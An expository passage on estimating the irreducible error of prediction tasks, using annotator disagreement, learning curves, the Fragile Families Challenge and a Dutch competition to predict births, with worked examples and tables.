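One way to estimate the irreducible variance is to collect a second, independent label for the same input. Two such labels differ with probability 2p(x)(1 − p(x)), which is twice the variance of the label at x, so half the disagreement rate is an unbiased estimate, however complicated p(x) is. In the three-condition example with c unrecorded, pairs of labels disagree 21% of the time, which gives the correct variance of 0.105.

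The disagreement rate does not determine the lowest possible error rate. A rate of 21% could mean that 42% of cases are fair coin tosses and the rest are certain, so the Bayes risk is 21%. It could also mean that every case has an 11.9% chance of the less likely label, so the Bayes risk is 11.9%. These are the two extremes. If D is the disagreement rate, Cover and Hart's bound gives

½(1 − √(1 − 2D)) ≤ Bayes risk ≤ D.

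The true value in the example, 15%, lies between them. The two labels must also be independent. If c is the same for every case within a season, two mixed cases from one season always have the same label, so the two cases in each pair must come from different seasons.

When inputs do not repeat, the error rate of the nearest-neighbour rule can replace D if we assume that similar inputs have similar label probabilities. If the labels come from a table of old coin tosses, the nearest-neighbour rule errs half the time, and the formula wrongly gives a lower limit of 50%.

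Even when the assumption holds, learning may be slow. *Learning to Benchmark* (2019) gives an estimator of the Bayes risk whose mean squared error shrinks in proportion to N^(−2γ/(γ+d)), where N is the sample size, d is the number of features and γ measures the smoothness of the distributions. With γ = 1, halving the root mean squared error takes 8 times as many cases for two features and 2,048 times as many for ten.

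### Several annotators per case

For images and documents, researchers can get repeated labels by asking several people. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) proposed a simple estimate of the Bayes risk. It is the average over all cases of the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the probability that a case has label 1. If the true probabilities are known for 10,000 cases, the estimate is within 0.7 percentage points of the Bayes risk with 95% confidence. The method does not use the features, so a hospital could apply it to doctors' stated confidence without sharing any patient records.

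The true probabilities are rarely available. If researchers use the share of annotators who vote for label 1 instead, their estimate of the irreducible error is too low on average. The table shows this for the three-condition example, where each vote is an independent draw from P(y|x).

| Votes per case | Average estimate of the Bayes risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 10.5% |
| 10 | 14.4% |
| 50 | 15.0% |

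A single vote makes every case look certain. Three votes on a mixed record are unanimous 37% of the time, and the method then counts it as certain too. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) proved in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that the average estimate is never too high. With m votes per case, the shortfall shrinks like 1/m if the probabilities stay away from one half, and like 1/√m in the worst case.

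More seriously, the annotators may be doing a different task from the one that produced the original labels. CIFAR-10H contains about 50 human votes for each test image in CIFAR-10. Ishida and colleagues split the ten classes into two groups, such as animals and artefacts, in four ways. In all four cases, an image model called a Vision Transformer had a lower error rate than the estimated Bayes risk, which should be impossible.

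Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the model had overfitted the test images, but its error rate was also below their estimate on a new set of images. The likely explanation is that the two sets of labels were made differently. The creators of CIFAR-10 found the images by searching for class names and then shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels. The annotators of CIFAR-10H saw only the shrunken images, so they were less certain. When Ishida and colleagues drew the test labels from these annotators' votes instead, the model's error rate was equal to the estimate or slightly above it. Their estimate was therefore a lower limit on the error in predicting the annotators' votes and did not apply to the original labels.

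Stated probabilities can mislead even when they are calibrated. In the three-condition example, the estimated Bayes risk for the calibrated forecaster who always says 40% is 40%, but the true value is 15%. A forecaster who uses only condition a gives an estimate of 25%. In general, calibrated forecasts give the Bayes risk for someone who knows only the forecast, which is at least as high as the Bayes risk for the full record. Ushio and colleagues showed that isotonic calibration solves this problem if the forecasts rank the cases correctly. This method replaces each forecast with an observed frequency of label 1, constrained so that higher forecasts never get lower frequencies.

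Ishida and colleagues applied their estimate to decisions on papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They converted each paper's average review score into a probability of acceptance, and got a Bayes risk between 6.8% and 9.6% for each year from 2017 to 2023. This assumes that each decision is effectively a coin toss with that probability of acceptance. The Bayes risk here is the lowest error rate possible for someone who sees only the average score, and someone who has also read the reviews might do better.

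Researchers can check an estimator on real data by adding a known amount of label noise. By the formula for random label errors, if the Bayes risk is 15%, flipping 20% of the labels should raise it to 29%. The FeeBee framework, published in 2021, uses this idea. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) extends it to two other scores that are more informative when one label is rare. However, an estimator can follow the formula and still be wrong. For example, one that always reported the error rate of the rule "a" would give 25% before the flips and 35% after, as the formula predicts, but both figures are too high.

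### The floor of a learning curve

Another method needs only one label per case. Researchers train a model on samples of increasing size and fit a curve to its error rate, usually of the form

error with n cases = floor + A · n^(−α).

The fitted floor is sensitive to small inaccuracies in the measured error rates. Suppose the error rate is 20% with 1,000 training cases, 18% with 4,000 and 17% with 16,000. Each fourfold increase brings half the improvement of the previous one, so the fitted floor is 16%. With a test set of 1,000 cases, the 17% figure could easily be 0.4 points too high or too low by chance. If it were 17.4%, the fitted floor would be 17.1%, and if it were 16.6%, the floor would be 13.3%.

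Even with exact data, the floor of a learning curve applies only to the learning method. The three-condition problem has zero Bayes risk when c is recorded, but a learner limited to lists of required conditions levels off at 15% error. A pseudorandom function also has zero Bayes risk, yet any efficient learner stays at about 50% error. A learning curve can therefore show that more data will not help a particular method, but its floor is only an upper limit on the Bayes risk.

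### School grades at fifteen

The predictability of a person's life is especially hard to assess, because nobody can observe the same life twice. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children at age 15, using data that a long-running study of families in large US cities had collected between the children's birth and age 9. For average school grades, on a scale from 1 to 4, the teams had 12,942 features and 2,121 training cases.

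The best model had an R² of 0.19 on held-out children, meaning it removed 19% of the squared error that comes from always predicting the training average. That left 81%, so its typical (root-mean-square) error was still 90% (√0.81) as large as the error from predicting the average.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues investigated why in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They split the squared error into irreducible error and what they call learning error, the squared distance between the prediction and the average grade of children with identical records. They then interviewed 40 families, favouring those whose child's grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted. The lead interviewer did not know the child's actual or predicted grades. The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error.

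Some important events happened after the last measurement. Charles attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could supervise him. In the term whose grades the study recorded, he worked in the basement instead and often played video games. His grade average was 1.75, but the model had predicted 3.15. His mother then banned him from working in the basement, and his grades recovered. No data from before age 10 could have included this episode.

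Other facts were available at the time, but nobody recorded them. When Lola was young, her mother was involved in illegal activities that put the family at risk. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning, and her grandparents provided an address that let her attend a better school. A survey could have asked about such support. Lola's grade average was 3.75, while the predicted average was 3.04.

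The study measured some features too coarsely. At age 9, Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four options. In the interview, she said that they had physical fights and that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. The model could not distinguish her from children whose mothers were merely distant, and it predicted an average of 2.71 when hers was 1.25.

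These stories show how each source can work, but not how much error it causes, and they cannot separate irreducible error from learning error. Separating the two for Lola would require the average grade of children with exactly her record, and probably no other child has it. Even if every feature were a yes-or-no question, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. The Challenge therefore shows only that irreducible error accounts for at most about 81% of the variance in grades.

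More children in the sample would reduce only the learning error, and more features could increase it. Lundberg and colleagues imagine an expert who selects 1,000 features and allows only pairwise interactions, which would still leave 500,500 coefficients to estimate. They also did not find in the interviews any small set of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

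A different label might be easier to predict. Charles's one bad term would have mattered much less if the study had averaged his grades over several years.

### Hundreds of outcomes from the same families

To test whether school grades are unusually hard to predict, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, including health, friendships and family finances (*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, 2026). They had more than 15,000 features from birth to age 9, and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They chose the best model on one part of the data and tested it on another, so that a model that did well by chance would not inflate the results.

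The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The most predictable outcomes were mostly stable characteristics.

| Outcome at age 15 | R² |
|---|---|
| Whether the child's biological parents are married | 0.63 |
| Height, from several measurements | 0.62 |
| Household income | 0.53 |
| Median of all 484 outcomes | 0.03 |

The complex models also added little to simple ones. For each outcome, Cantrell and colleagues fitted a regression on the single feature most closely related to it. Using the chosen model instead raised R² by a median of 0.01. Height needed a second feature. The child's sex alone gave an R² of 0.33, and adding the child's height percentile at age 9 raised it to 0.62, the same as the best model.

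As Charles's case suggests, scales that combine several survey questions were somewhat easier to predict than other outcomes, with a median R² of 0.06 compared with 0.02.

These results also give only upper limits on the irreducible error. Before training a model, the procedure ranked the features individually and kept at most 50, so it would tend to discard features that predict an outcome only in combination, like the two coins whose tosses jointly determine a label. The sample was also small, with at most 2,121 families, because Cantrell and colleagues set aside the other half of the data for a final check. However, their automated procedure did about as well as the Challenge's winning teams on the outcomes that both studied.

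### Births in the Netherlands

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Dutch competition to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to 2020. The 147 participants worked with a national survey, and some also used government registers covering the whole population, which removed the limit on sample size.

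| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases with known outcomes | 987 | about 4 million |
| Share of people who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| Precision of the best model | 91% | 55% |
| Recall of the best model | 66% | 64% |
| F1 score of the best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Simulated ceiling for F1 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

Precision is the share of predicted births that happened, and recall is the share of actual births that the model predicted. The F1 score combines them:

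F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Predicting "no child" for everyone would be right for 85% of people in the registers, but its F1 score would be zero because its recall would be zero. F1 has its own upper limit in any problem with uncertain labels. In the three-condition example with c unrecorded, the best rule for F1 is "a and b", which has 100% precision and 62.5% recall, giving an F1 score of 0.77.

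The scores of 0.76 and 0.59 are not directly comparable because F1 depends on how common the event is. The best register model found 64% of the people who had a child and wrongly flagged about 9% of the others. If births had been as common as in the survey, the same two rates would have given an F1 of about 0.65.

To make the comparison fairer, Sivak and colleagues reduced the share of births in the survey data to match the registers, which lowered the survey score to 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.69). They also tested both models on the same people, and the register model had the larger squared error. So the register model's 4 million training cases did not make up for whatever the registers lacked compared with the survey.

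Much of the difference came from the survey's questions about whether and when people intended to have children, information that the registers do not contain. A simple model using only these intentions had an F1 score of 0.64, and just 38% of the submitted survey models beat it.

More data of the same kind would probably not help much. The register model improved very little beyond about 100,000 training cases, and changing the method did not help either. The winner was an ensemble of decision trees with an F1 score of 0.59, while a transformer trained on sequences of life events and a fine-tuned large language model both reached 0.57. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. The survey results suggest that the error levels off partly because of features missing from the registers, even though the flat learning curve looks like a floor on the error.

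### A ceiling from the biology of conception

People with identical recorded features can still differ in whether they have a child within three years. Suppose a couple has a 5% chance each month of a conception that leads to a birth, and must conceive within the first 27 months to have the child in time. Their chance of having no child in time is 0.95²⁷, or about 25%.

Sivak and colleagues estimated how far such chances limit prediction by simulating births:

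1. They created an artificial population by drawing people's ages, partnership status and intentions from real survey answers.
2. People with a partner who wanted a child within three years tried to conceive every month. The simulation decided at random whether they conceived and whether the pregnancy led to a birth, using probabilities from medical research.
3. Nobody else had a child, except for a few people with partners who had one through contraceptive failure, again chosen at random.
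4. A simple model then learned to predict the simulated births from age, partnership and intentions. Its F1 score is the ceiling.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same result. Suppose 90% of people who try to have a child succeed in time, and the model predicts a birth for everyone who tries, so its precision is 90%. If contraceptive failure causes 1% of births, the model's recall is 99% and its F1 score is 0.94. If it causes 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned, recall is 83% and F1 is 0.86. These are the two ends of the survey range in the table.

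The simulation gives a lower limit on error, which data alone could not, but the limit depends on the simulation's assumptions. Several of these make births too easy to predict. In the simulation, nobody changes their mind, loses a job or separates from a partner, and people without a partner never have children. Couples who want a child start trying at once and never stop. These assumptions probably make the limit on error too low.

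Other assumptions could make the ceiling too low. The simulation treats all differences in fertility between people of the same age as chance, but genetic or health data might predict some of them. Unplanned births may also be partly predictable, because contraceptive use varies with age, education and income. Sivak and colleagues think their ceiling is more likely to be too high than too low.

To reach the simulated limit, the best survey model would have to raise its recall from 66% to between 83% and 99% without losing precision. Better features or methods might close part of this gap, but some of it may come from kinds of chance that the simulation leaves out. We cannot tell from the study how much each contributes.

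### Limits for a task and limits for good

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that such limits always depend on the available information, so researchers should not call an outcome unpredictable. An outcome that is hard to predict from today's data may be easy to predict from future data. They use the work of Lundberg and colleagues as an example, and propose a different way to divide the error:

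outcome − prediction = model error + error from measuring labels + error from measuring features + ε.

Yan and Rahal compare the current model with an ideal one that has the best possible features, perfect measurements and the true function. The error from falling short of the ideal in these three respects is epistemic, so research can reduce it. The remaining error, ε, is aleatoric, and even the ideal model would have it. Since nobody has the ideal features, they conclude that nobody can measure ε or know how close current predictions are to the limit.

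Lundberg and colleagues' definition allows for most of this. They define a task by its features and outcome, which together determine its irreducible error. Asking Lola about her neighbours or giving Hennessey a fifth answer option would create a new task with its own irreducible error. Yan and Rahal's objection is right if someone treats the R² of 0.19 as a fact about children's lives in general, but it does not count against the definition.

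The meaning of ε is also clear only once the task is defined. If the ideal features can come from any time, they could include the child's school report at age 15, and ε would be zero. If they must come from before age 10, Charles's term in the basement contributes to ε, except for any part that was foreseeable by then. Yan and Rahal recognise that predictions further into the future have more aleatoric error, but their formula does not specify a cut-off date. Lundberg and colleagues include one in the definition of the task.

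Lundberg and colleagues suspect that life outcomes will usually be hard to predict from long-term surveys, while Yan and Rahal think that predicting the course of people's lives may one day be trivial. The two studies from 2026 support the more cautious view for existing data, since neither thousands of models per outcome nor millions of training cases led to accurate predictions. But neither study used every kind of data that researchers could collect. The Dutch competition, for example, had no genetic data and excluded medical treatments and prescriptions.

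Both groups recommend varying one part of a task at a time and measuring how the error changes. Sivak and colleagues did this by giving the best survey model the register model's predictions as an extra feature, which raised its F1 score from 0.63 to 0.68 for people with data from both sources. Some of what the survey model could not predict was therefore predictable from other records. They expect much less improvement in predicting conception itself, which would require data on individual menstrual cycles and events inside cells. They consider much of this uncertainty irreducible in practice, even if not in principle.
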